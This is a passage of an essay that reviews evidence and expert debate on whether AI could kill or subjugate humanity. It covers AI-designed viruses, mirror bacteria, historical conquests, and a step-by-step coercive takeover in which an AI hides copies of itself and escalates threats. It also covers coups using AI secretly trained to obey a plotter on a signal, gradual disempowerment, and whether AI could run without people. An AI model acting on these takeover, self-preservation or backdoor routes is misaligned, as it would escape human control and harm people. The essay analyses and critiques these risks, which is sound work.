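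Xing's comparison with drugs is imperfect, since a drug has to help patients without harming them, and causing harm is generally easier. But a disease that could threaten the species would still have to do many things well, such as spread easily between people and get past their immune defences. His point about supply controls is strongest for a system that has to obtain materials itself, and weaker for Larsen's scenario, in which the dupe already has a laboratory and a legitimate reason to order supplies. That person would still have to make the organism work, and colleagues might wonder what it was for.

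The limited evidence supports Xing about the present. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reviewed studies of how much AI helps people with biological tasks and found that it helps far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In one randomised trial with 153 participants, novices who could use AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing laboratory tasks than those without them, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In a separate study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. A later analysis argued that researchers have overstated how much hands-on skill matters, so the question remains open even for current models.

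The trial also tested something much weaker than Larsen's scenario, in which a superintelligence advises experts. Its participants were novices using models that are now well over a year old. Even so, in its report, RAND did not expect AI to act alone in this field. Its scenario for an attack with new pathogens had humans overseeing and carrying out the work, as the Los Angeles Times noted.

### What the AI-designed viruses show

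In August 2026 *Science* published an experiment that both sides of this dispute can use. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported the first complete genomes that AI had designed and that worked as viruses. The team, from Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute, made bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They used the phage ΦX174 as a template because scientists have studied it for decades and it does not infect people.

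The models they used, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature* describes the steps. After general training on the DNA of millions of organisms, the researchers trained the models further on about 14,000 genomes from ΦX174's virus family. The models then wrote thousands of possible genomes. The researchers picked 285, had the DNA made and put it into *E. coli* bacteria to see whether it would produce new viruses. Sixteen of the designs (about 5.6%) worked.

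That was an advance because a genome is harder to design than a gene. Its parts interact, so the models had to get them all right at once. King and colleagues note that a single mutation can leave even a very simple genome unable to function. Some of the models' designs were unusual, including a phage that packs its DNA using a protein only distantly related to the one in ΦX174. Some of the phages killed *E. coli* faster than ΦX174 did, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. A mixture of them also killed strains that had become resistant to ΦX174, so such viruses could be useful against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

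The new phages were still fairly close to natural ones. They carry between 67 and 392 mutations compared with the nearest natural strain, which is at most about 7% of ΦX174's roughly 5,400 letters of DNA. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the phages are more than 90% similar to known ones and dangerous only to *E. coli*. A later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that Evo 2's working phages were also closely related to known sequences. *From prompts to genomes* notes that a model can write plausible DNA for an organism that could never live.

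The experiment shows that AI can design a working virus, but not that it can design one that infects humans, let alone one that spreads among them and kills nearly all of them. Chan and colleagues treat these as separate achievements, and they found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and confirming that it worked.

Testing would also be much harder. The Stanford team could accept 269 failures because bacteria are cheap and grow quickly, and tests show overnight whether a phage works. Nobody could test hundreds of candidate human diseases that way without attracting attention, and results from cells or animals do not reliably show how a disease would spread through a human population. A better model would need fewer attempts, but anyone designing a global plague would still be guessing at some of its behavior outside the laboratory.

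The developers of Evo 2 tried to make it safer by leaving viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. It does poorly on proteins from human viruses, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*. Some of that weakness therefore comes from the developers' choice, and others could choose differently. In Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, warn that further training can partly undo this safeguard. They say it is still unclear how easy that would be and how much ability it could restore.

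Allison Berke, who works on AI and security at RAND, told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of how quickly an early ability to design viruses would become a complete one. It might take six months, a year, or much longer. The *Science* paper first appeared as a preprint in September 2025, so the result has been public for longer than its publication date suggests.

### Mirror life and molecular machines

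A weapon that spread by itself through the natural world could reach isolated people, and two technologies that nobody has yet built might be able to spread this way.

One is mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Life on Earth uses only left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chan and colleagues report that scientists fear such an organism might go undetected by immune systems and spread both as an infection and as an invasive species. A disease that lived in soil and water could reach an island without a ship, so isolation would protect people much less.

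Scientists have made mirror-image proteins and some of the machinery a mirror cell would need, but no mirror organism that can reproduce. In December 2024, some of these scientists called for a halt to work on mirror organisms until the risks are better understood. They thought mirror bacteria might become possible within decades. AI could shorten that time, although current models predict mirror molecules poorly because they have little data to learn from. Nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would thrive in the wild, and even a severe ecological disaster would cause extinction only if every human shelter and countermeasure failed.

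The other candidate is molecular machinery, often called nanotechnology. In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines the size of molecules that could assemble products atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Some people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think it would use machines like these. In the worst case, the machines would multiply like bacteria, drift around the world and kill people everywhere. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that general-purpose assemblers would not work because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms precisely.

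Drexler is partly right, since living cells are full of molecular machines and copy themselves. But cells took billions of years to evolve, and they need water, raw materials and a tolerable temperature, which suggests that self-copying machines would have limits too. Nothing in biology shows that a machine could escape those needs while also growing faster than bacteria and overcoming every defence.

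AI has made progress on one part of the problem, the design of new molecules. Chan and colleagues describe proteins that AI designed to bind to a chosen target, including some that Claude designed autonomously and that worked in laboratory tests. But a protein that binds to a target is far simpler than a device that gathers materials and builds a copy of itself, and no one has made such a device without borrowing from living things. A far more capable AI might still build one, but there is little basis for estimating how likely that is or how many years of experiments it would take.

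### Can anyone assess methods that nobody has thought of?

Critics object that RAND's study considered only three methods, all familiar, and gave no reason why a superintelligence would keep to them. They argue that listing the options of something much smarter than oneself means claiming to know how it thinks. Soares makes the same objection to worries about nuclear weapons. He fears an AI system "that can start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes", or with something more advanced. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

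Khlaaf considers this lack of detail a fundamental flaw. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that people can prove or disprove them, or they become like religious arguments. No experiment could rule out that a superintelligence would find a method no human can imagine. Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", which is acceptable in casual conversation or a debate but a poor basis for laws, which need a chain of physical evidence.

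Both sides are partly right. A committee that listed every possible weapon in 1930 would have left out nuclear bombs, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. A list of known methods is therefore bound to be incomplete, especially if AI speeds up science. But a method missing from the list would not necessarily kill everyone. Nuclear weapons were perhaps the most shocking military invention of the 20th century, yet RAND estimates that using the world's entire stock would still leave survivors.

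Khlaaf's criterion mainly casts doubt on confident estimates, though it does not prove that an unknown method is impossible. A person who cannot describe the method has trouble explaining why the chance that one exists is 90% and not 9%. Soares's comparison with chess does not fully answer this objection, because people have watched chess programs win many thousands of games, but nobody has seen an AI system invent a weapon from nothing.

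Parts of the claim can be tested. Researchers can check whether AI systems propose physical technologies that experts had missed, how often those proposals work when built, and how many failed attempts come first. In the phage experiment, for example, 16 of 285 attempts succeeded, but the designers had a well-known template and an easy test. Soares's argument would become much more plausible if later systems succeeded on the first try with organisms or machines unlike any known example, while a long run of failures would count against it. An invention would also have to reach the island, the submarine and the sealed shelter. Supporters of the argument can at least say how it might do that, even if they cannot say how it would work.

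## Could AI rule or enslave people without killing them all?

Scattered survivors are the main obstacle to extinction, but a ruler can tolerate a few of them. A government can control a country without knowing where everyone lives. To make people obey, an AI system would only have to stop them from organising a resistance that could beat it, and most people stop resisting without having to be killed.

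Critics of RAND's 2025 study say it overlooked this. By their account, those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and RAND asked only how hard it would be to kill everyone. Their example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The city's official list of the dead has 1,150 names, according to DutchNews' *First official list of victims of Rotterdam bombing published after 82 years* (2022). The country had about nine million inhabitants:

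1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

That is about one person in 7,800. The same share of today's world population would be roughly 1.1 million people.

### Why the Netherlands gave up

The percentage omits the soldiers and civilians who died elsewhere in the country. It also leaves out the invasion itself. The main raid, which killed 711 of the people on the list, came on the invasion's fifth day. Germany had sent in about 150,000 soldiers and 159 tanks. The Dutch had more soldiers, about 280,000, but hardly any armour, and by then almost no air force. German tanks had already crossed the southern bridges and cut the Dutch off from their allies. The day before the raid, the Dutch commander, General Henri Winkelman, had told the government that the situation was critical, and the queen and the cabinet had sailed for England.

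After bombing Rotterdam, the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht, The Hague, Haarlem and Amsterdam (Joods Monument, *Bombardment of Rotterdam*), and Winkelman signed the surrender. The threat worked because the bombers could come back, the Dutch could not stop them, and an army was ready to occupy the country. An AI system that destroyed one city by sabotaging a chemical plant would not have shown that it could destroy another.

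Winkelman could also expect that surrendering would save the other cities. People who thought an AI system would kill them anyway would gain nothing by giving in, so a system known to be pursuing human extinction would be bad at extortion.

The Dutch case is also much smaller than a takeover of the whole world. Winkelman could order nearly the whole Dutch army to stop fighting, though the surrender excluded the province of Zeeland, where troops fought on for a few more days. Nobody could surrender for every country, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. On the other hand, the occupation ended after five years because foreign armies defeated Germany, and an AI system that ruled the whole world would face no foreign armies.

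Rotterdam therefore supports the claim that control can require very few deaths, but the attacker there already had an overwhelming military advantage. How an AI system would get such an advantage is a separate problem.

### Small forces that conquered empires

The Spanish conquests in the Americas look more relevant to an attacker that starts out weak. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook. Two years later he controlled the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro ambushed and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while some 40,000 Inca soldiers waited nearby. He collected an enormous ransom in gold, executed Atahualpa in 1533 and took the city of Cuzco the same year. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists historians'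 explanations for the Spanish victories, including the Spaniards' audacity, their guns and horses, and divisions within the empires.

Local allies may have mattered most. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* notes that Cortés retook Tenochtitlán with new Indian allies after a three-month siege, and Pizarro made alliances with peoples who had their own quarrels with the Incas. The allies supplied numbers, food and local knowledge that a few hundred foreigners could not have had on their own. An AI system could also seek allies among the world's many rival states and aggrieved factions, negotiating with thousands of people at once in their own languages. A war might begin between people with AI advisers and people without them, and end with the advisers running the winning side. But people have been debating AI takeover for decades, while Cortés's allies had little way to foresee what Spanish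 rule would bring.

Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlán and badly weakened its army, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. An AI system would be immune to every human disease, a bigger advantage than the Spaniards had. But the Spaniards brought smallpox unintentionally, while an AI system would have to create or obtain a pathogen and get it released. Not every such conquest depended on disease, though. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal largely by persuading one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, to change sides.

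The Spaniards also arrived with steel, guns and horses. An AI system would have no weapons of its own, so it could rely only on weapons that people gave it or that it seized, and on helpers it hired.

An AI's worst disadvantage in trying to rule people would be having nowhere to retreat to. When Cortés fought the Aztecs, his men could eat local maize, and the Aztecs couldn't attack Spain. An AI system runs in data centres on its opponents' territory, using electricity they supply. To keep running, it would have to hide copies of itself, make people afraid to disconnect it, or have a powerful state on its side.

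Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. Japan faced far better-armed Western powers in the 19th century, but it had time to modernise and was not conquered. The successful Spanish conquests show that a conqueror need not begin with more power than everyone else combined. They provide little evidence about how often a weak attacker wins, and none about whether an AI could win against people who can cut off its electricity.

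### Ruling by threat

An AI system with weapons, or with control of something people could not live without, might take over by coercion. The attempt would have to go roughly as follows:

1. The system makes itself hard to switch off, for example by running copies in many countries.
2. It gains the means to do serious harm, such as a fleet of armed drones, a stock of pathogens or control of the power grid.
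3. It does enough damage to show that it can do more, and that nobody can stop it.
4. It demands something that seems cheaper than the next attack, such as control of a few more data centres or a weapons factory.
5. It uses each concession to add to its forces and its surveillance, until refusing is hopeless.

Controlling infrastructure would give an AI less power over people than controlling weapons would. Engineers can often restore a hacked power grid by hand, and a long blackout might shut down the attacker's own computers. Defenders also learn from each attack what to disconnect, so a system that stopped at step 3 would do terrible harm without gaining lasting power.

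This would change if people became unable to manage without AI. *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, imagines an AI that waits 100 years while people hand over their transport, factories, commerce and household work to it. It would then "simply turn itself off" and the world would go dark. Stock offers this as a way of killing people, though he does not believe in such doomsday scenarios. But an AI could also coerce people without weapons by threatening to stop working, much as workers do when they threaten to strike.

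After the surrender, the system would still have to govern the survivors, possibly for generations. It would have to detect sabotage, tell the guilty from the innocent and keep people fed. Human rulers need large numbers of police and informers to keep control. AI could do much of the surveillance, since software can read messages and track faces on a larger scale than any secret police, but it would still need people or machines to make arrests.

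### Seizing a state with AI

People might do much of this work for an AI system without meaning to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power.

Coups have always needed many people. Soldiers have to hold the parliament and the television station, officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them might refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need human agents in their security forces, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup restrains the worst abuses.

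A president, a general or the head of an AI company who wanted to rule alone would first need AI systems that obeyed him personally and ignored the law. A president might order the army to install such systems openly. A developer might secretly train the loyalty in, so that models already at work inside ministries would switch to obeying him on a signal. The plotter would then move AI into the jobs where people could stop a coup by refusing orders, such as flying drones, monitoring communications and paying the troops. Once those jobs no longer depended on people, he could arrest the opposition and cancel elections, and soldiers who might once have joined protesters would have no way to stop him.

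This would be easier for the AI than conquering a country from outside. The state already has weapons, prisons and tax records, and many citizens obey whoever appears to be the lawful government. But the AI would then control only one country, and its neighbours would still have armies.

The result might also be a human dictatorship. If the dictator could still remove the machines, AI would not have taken over, although people under the regime might see little difference. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* doubts that the dictator would stay in charge, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself, and a dictator who had replaced his army with machines would have no human force to use against them.

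### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues describe a third way for people to lose control. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people, and that AI could end that dependence. In their account, this loss of control would not require an attack, a plot or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. As of January 2025, labour received about 60% of US economic output, as it had for over a century. If AI became better and cheaper at nearly all work, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and most income would no longer go to workers.

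The same thing could then happen to governments, which have educated their citizens and given them rights partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines for police, could also ignore its citizens more easily. Culture might also drift away from human interests. Ideas that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but ideas that AI systems passed among themselves would not need human followers to survive.

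A remedy in one area can cause harm in another. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would have food and shelter, but they would rely on the state when it no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The team thinks this could plausibly end in extinction. Either outcome would count as a takeover if people could not reverse it, even if no AI had ever threatened them.

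Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds such a smooth decline implausible. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and has society slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have fought over new technologies throughout history, and their reactions could slow the adoption of AI, reverse it or send countries in different directions. He thinks the most serious upheavals might even come before the technology, as people respond to what they expect it to do.

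Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to use some of their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and they expect countries to fear falling behind their rivals. Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but they might not win. Strikes and tax revolts work because employers need workers and governments need taxes. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, when people's loss of influence was still slight and easy to dismiss.

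### What forced labour would be worth

An AI ruler would have a use for human workers as long as mines, power stations and chip factories could not run without them. It might not have to force anyone. Stock imagines an AI of middling intelligence that decides to make people its servants and let them think it was their own idea. He asks why any artificial superintelligence would want to get rid of humans, who already build data centres, mine rare earths, manufacture chips and connect AI to their weapons.

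An AI system with money could pay people, who would probably work better for wages than under guard, and this is a good reason to doubt that it would use forced labour. People who build data centres today work for companies that hope to make a profit, and they can quit. Their work may make a later AI takeover easier, but it becomes subjugation only if they can no longer quit.

The value of human labour would also fall as robots got cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $5 a day to feed, house and treat a forced labourer and another $5 to guard him, and that he works ten hours. Suppose that a robot lasts for 20,000 hours of work, does the same job at the same speed, and needs $0.50 an hour for power and repairs:

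- labourer: $10 ÷ 10 hours = $1.00 an hour
- robot that costs $20,000: $1.00 + $0.50 = $1.50 an hour
- robot that costs $8,000: $0.40 + $0.50 = $0.90 an hour

The ruler would save money by using people if robots cost $20,000 each, but below $10,000, a labourer would cost more than the robot that could replace him. This change would come at different times in different jobs, perhaps last in those that involve delicate handwork or awkward spaces.

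Some people hope that comparative advantage would protect human workers even then, because two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But the principle does not guarantee that a person's work is worth more than the food, land and energy that keep the person alive. A footnote in *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions the alternative of using a drone, which needs no wages.

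Forced labour would be useful to an AI ruler only until robots could do the same work. Until then, the miners and electricians who kept its machines running could sabotage them or walk out. Once robots replaced them, people would lose that leverage, and the AI would no longer have an economic reason to keep them alive.

### How many people would die?

Whether people survived would then depend mostly on what the AI cared about. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the death toll if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He put the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25%, from three causes:

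| Cause | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| Killing people to win power or keep it | 5% |
| An active wish to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them | 4% |

In the other 75% of cases, he guessed that about 35% of people would die on average. The expected share of people killed is then:

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

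Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the numbers are guesses, so his reasoning is more useful than the figures. He thinks unrestrained industrial growth would kill everyone if the AI systems had no reason to prevent it. But keeping people alive would take very little. It would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the systems could eventually gather from space. Even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough. He puts the chance of such a preference at about 85%, and the chance that it would fail to protect people at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and works (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

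A commenter accepted the logic but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about motive, which evidence about robots or weapons would not settle. Survival could also be grim. An AI system with only a very slight preference for keeping people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter.

Capability matters more to how many people die during the takeover itself. Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people, because they would have more trouble winning any other way. A system with only a slight advantage might release a pandemic to cripple its opponents, whereas an overwhelmingly powerful one would not need to. Failed attempts could kill many people too. But a weak system that killed people could also lose the human allies it still needed, as Cortés would have lost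 his.

### From ruling people to killing them all

For an AI system that means to survive, ruling people should require less than exterminating them. It would not have to reach every isolated person, or be able to maintain and multiply itself and its machinery without human help. Killing a few people could also frighten many others into obeying. But ruling takes skills that mass killing does not, because the ruler has to watch people, make credible promises and put down revolts for as long as it rules. A person or an AI system willing to die with everyone else might be able to release a terrible pathogen without being able to govern a village.

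A secure takeover would remove most of the obstacles to extinction that RAND's team identified. The AI would no longer have to hide its preparations from inspectors, because they would answer to it. It could run the chemical plants openly, control the food supply, and make people report where others lived. The critics who cite Rotterdam conclude that a system in control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

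That conclusion holds only for an AI ruler that can survive without people. An AI that still relied on human miners, electricians and chip makers would destroy itself by killing them, even if it had complete control.

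## Could AI survive if people were gone?

In her January 2026 essay *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky borrowed, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the AI systems and the chips, power supply and robots that sustain them. Besides repairing what already exists, it would have to build more data centres, find new raw materials when the old sources ran out, and guard against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

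The definition depends on what people have handed over as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI system knew how to run a power station, but people still did all the work there. If the people died, it would have to find robots and get them to the station before its own electricity failed. Cotra accepts this because she thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to let AI do every job in its own production once it can. She expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay them by a couple of years at most. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to hand over control slowly, would presumably expect a longer delay.

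### Killing everyone too early

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace founded, argues that if an AI killed everyone in a society like the present one, before AI is self-sufficient, the AI would not survive either. The group was replying to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

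Dependence on people restrains only an AI or a user that cares about surviving. A system with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts points out that a system without such goals would also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. But it might still do so because a person told it to. Some people do commit murder-suicide, and a person who wanted everyone dead, themselves included, would not care if the data centres shut down a day later.

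An AI that wanted to survive might still act against people before it could survive without them. It could overestimate its ability to make repairs it had never tried. Or it might expect people to delete it next month, and so prefer a poor chance of surviving alone to no chance at all.

AI might not have to be fully self-sufficient, either. Vermeer said in Scientific American that it would need to be independent of human support, but that independence has to last only until the killing is finished. A system that could run for ten years on what people left behind might have time to finish, even if it could never build a new chip.

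### How long would the power last?

The electricity would fail quickly. Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, worked through the problem for a reader who had watched *Dawn of the Dead*. Una had spent months in the control rooms of power stations around the world, and gave these rough times for North American stations that suddenly lost their staff:

| Type of station | Time it might run unattended | Likely reason for stopping |
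| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 12–18 hours | Unanswered alarms, or no one to move coal to the burners |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | An event that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The grid would collapse before most of its power stations failed on their own. When one station drops out, voltage falls along the lines, and automatic protection devices disconnect more of the network. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. This informal estimate dates from the years after the August 2003 blackout, when coal still supplied half of US electricity, so the details are out of date. But that blackout took down more than 265 power plants within hours, even with operators trying to stop it.

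Restarting the grid would be harder than keeping it running. The 2021 paper *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* describes a severe pandemic in which power stations shut down automatically and too few workers remain to restart them. Phones, water and fuel extraction then fail, and so do deliveries of the parts engineers would need to repair the grid.

Backup generators would not keep an AI running for long. According to National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013), emergency diesel generators have a 40% failure rate, and most are designed to run for a day or less. But a small local grid with solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls might run by itself for weeks, possibly years. A sudden blackout would therefore stop most copies of an AI, but some could survive on such a grid, especially if the AI had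 prepared.

Those copies would still need cooling. Bloomberg's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025) reported that a data centre near Chicago that handles trillions of dollars of trades a day went down for ten hours in November 2025. The cooling system was overloaded, and the first attempts to repair it knocked out several chillers. The operator, CyrusOne, blamed human error, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*. An unattended building would avoid such mistakes, but nobody would be there to fix a chiller that failed for another reason.

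### How long would the chips last?

AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. Suppose chips last six years on average and fail at random, so that an old chip is no more likely than a new one to fail in the coming month. The share still working after *t* years is then e^(−t/6):

- after 5 years: e^(−5/6) ≈ 43%
- after 10 years: e^(−10/6) ≈ 19%
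- after 20 years: e^(−20/6) ≈ 4%

Ten million chips would fall to about 1.9 million after ten years and to a thousand after about 55. That would give AI plenty of time to look for a way to survive.

The real decline could be faster or slower. Chips wear out with age, so the few that last for decades in this calculation may fail sooner. If every chip failed at six years old, none would be left in year seven. But chips in storage should age more slowly than chips running hot day and night, so an AI could switch most of them off and save them as spares. It could also use new chips still in warehouses.

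The machines around the chips might fail first. IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that share of the remaining machines stopped for good each month, between 54% and 78% would still work after a year, and fewer than 10% after ten years.

Many failures are not permanent, though. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Some faults went away only when someone reset the chip or rebooted the machine, and one such recovery took 23 hours. The whole system went down eight times because of networks, file systems, maintenance or a tornado, and never because of a GPU. An AI with the right permissions could do many of the reboots itself, but replacing a dead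 chip or a cable requires physically handling the hardware.

An AI with a few robots could scavenge much of what it needed. A good electrical engineer could connect a solar panel, some car batteries and a server using parts from abandoned shops, and an AI with the same skill could tell a robot how to do it. More salvaged panels and chips would let it run more copies of itself. The robots might also build more robots out of scrap, but these would probably be clumsier than the originals, which would be wearing out. The number of working robots would grow only if they could repair and replace one another faster than they broke, and nobody has tried this with existing robots.

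A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it never considers these problems from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to reduce them. The complaint is fair, but an AI with long-term goals would still be risking everything on skills it had never used. To be confident in them, it would have to practise, and people are much more likely to notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid than to notice it lying about its aims.

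*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* imagines an AI that gets around this by secretly ruling one country through human puppets while its robots build more robots. The essay guesses that this might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, but also that the hidden economy would have to grow about as large as the world's. Hiding that from satellites and foreign governments seems close to impossible. But AI might not have to practice in secret, because it could learn the work openly if companies paid it to run their factories.

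### Making new chips

Scavenging only postpones the need to manufacture. Cotra writes that, with the current supply chain, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, construct buildings to house the finished chips, and build new power stations to run them.

Few places can do the hardest steps in making AI hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). Globaia's map of AI's physical supply chain has 109 stages in 15 countries, and at 32 of those stages a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that the organisations involved form a network more than a chain, so a failure at one chokepoint can spread to many others.

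A heavily automated sector can still depend on people. According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, removing all the humans from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. A combine harvester does the work of hundreds of farmhands, but it needs people to drive, fuel and repair it.

An AI without human customers could accept much worse chips, which might shorten the supply chain it would need. Today's factories use the most complicated lithography machines ever built because they make huge numbers of chips cheaply. An electron beam can draw the same kind of pattern with simpler equipment, but far more slowly, because it works line by line. An AI with decades available might be able to use this slower method, though it would still need pure silicon, clean rooms and chemicals.

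### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expects AI to master the whole chain soon. In January 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagreed, and in June the magazine *Asterisk* published a debate between them, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

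Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10%. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen. His doubts are mainly about AI's physical bodies, and he would not be surprised if it had the necessary mental abilities within ten years.

Humanoid robots can walk and dance, but Lee says it is much harder for them to pick something up without crushing it. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. Collier brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that current sensors cannot record the signals a robot would need to learn human dexterity. Robots might manage with other senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

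Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If she is right, a better model could make thousands of existing robots useful almost at once, and the remaining question would be how many more to build. She asked Lee whether they should simply extrapolate, as people do with solar panels, if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee accepted that falling costs are fairly predictable once mass production begins, but said that durability is not.

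Lee's example of a robot that wears out a motor in its elbow after a week shows why durability matters so much. The number of repairs needed each year is the number of robots at work divided by how long each one runs before it breaks. To keep ten million at work:

- if each runs for a week: 10 million × 52 = 520 million repairs a year
- if each runs for ten years: 10 million ÷ 10 = 1 million repairs a year

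A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee contrasts it with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Even after someone builds a robot that can do everything a human body can, he thinks it would take ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap ones.

His pessimism comes from watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots made by the company Starship carrying lunches around a university campus, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he admits he cannot say exactly why. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and hardly anyone could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. These examples are good evidence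 that reliability takes longer to achieve than people expect, but weaker evidence about the future Cotra has in mind, in which AI systems do much of the engineering.

The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Electricity companies have the same weakness. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls the loss of institutional knowledge a devastating risk for these companies, which would have to spend enormous sums to regain it if enough of their staff died.

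Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there to learn from, because automating their jobs is profitable, and that future systems may be able to relearn a job by reading the manuals and improving through trial and error. Relearning could happen after the workers had died, but only if the power and the spare chips lasted long enough.

Lee was less sure that automating chip factories would pay. An owner would save the wages of several thousand people, but the machines might not run any faster, and he assumes that factories have already automated most of the routine work. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and Collier noted that the United States struggles to find trained staff for new plants. Lee agreed that more factories would be very profitable,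 but he suspects that the difficulty of moving expertise from Taiwan limits them more than a shortage of workers does.

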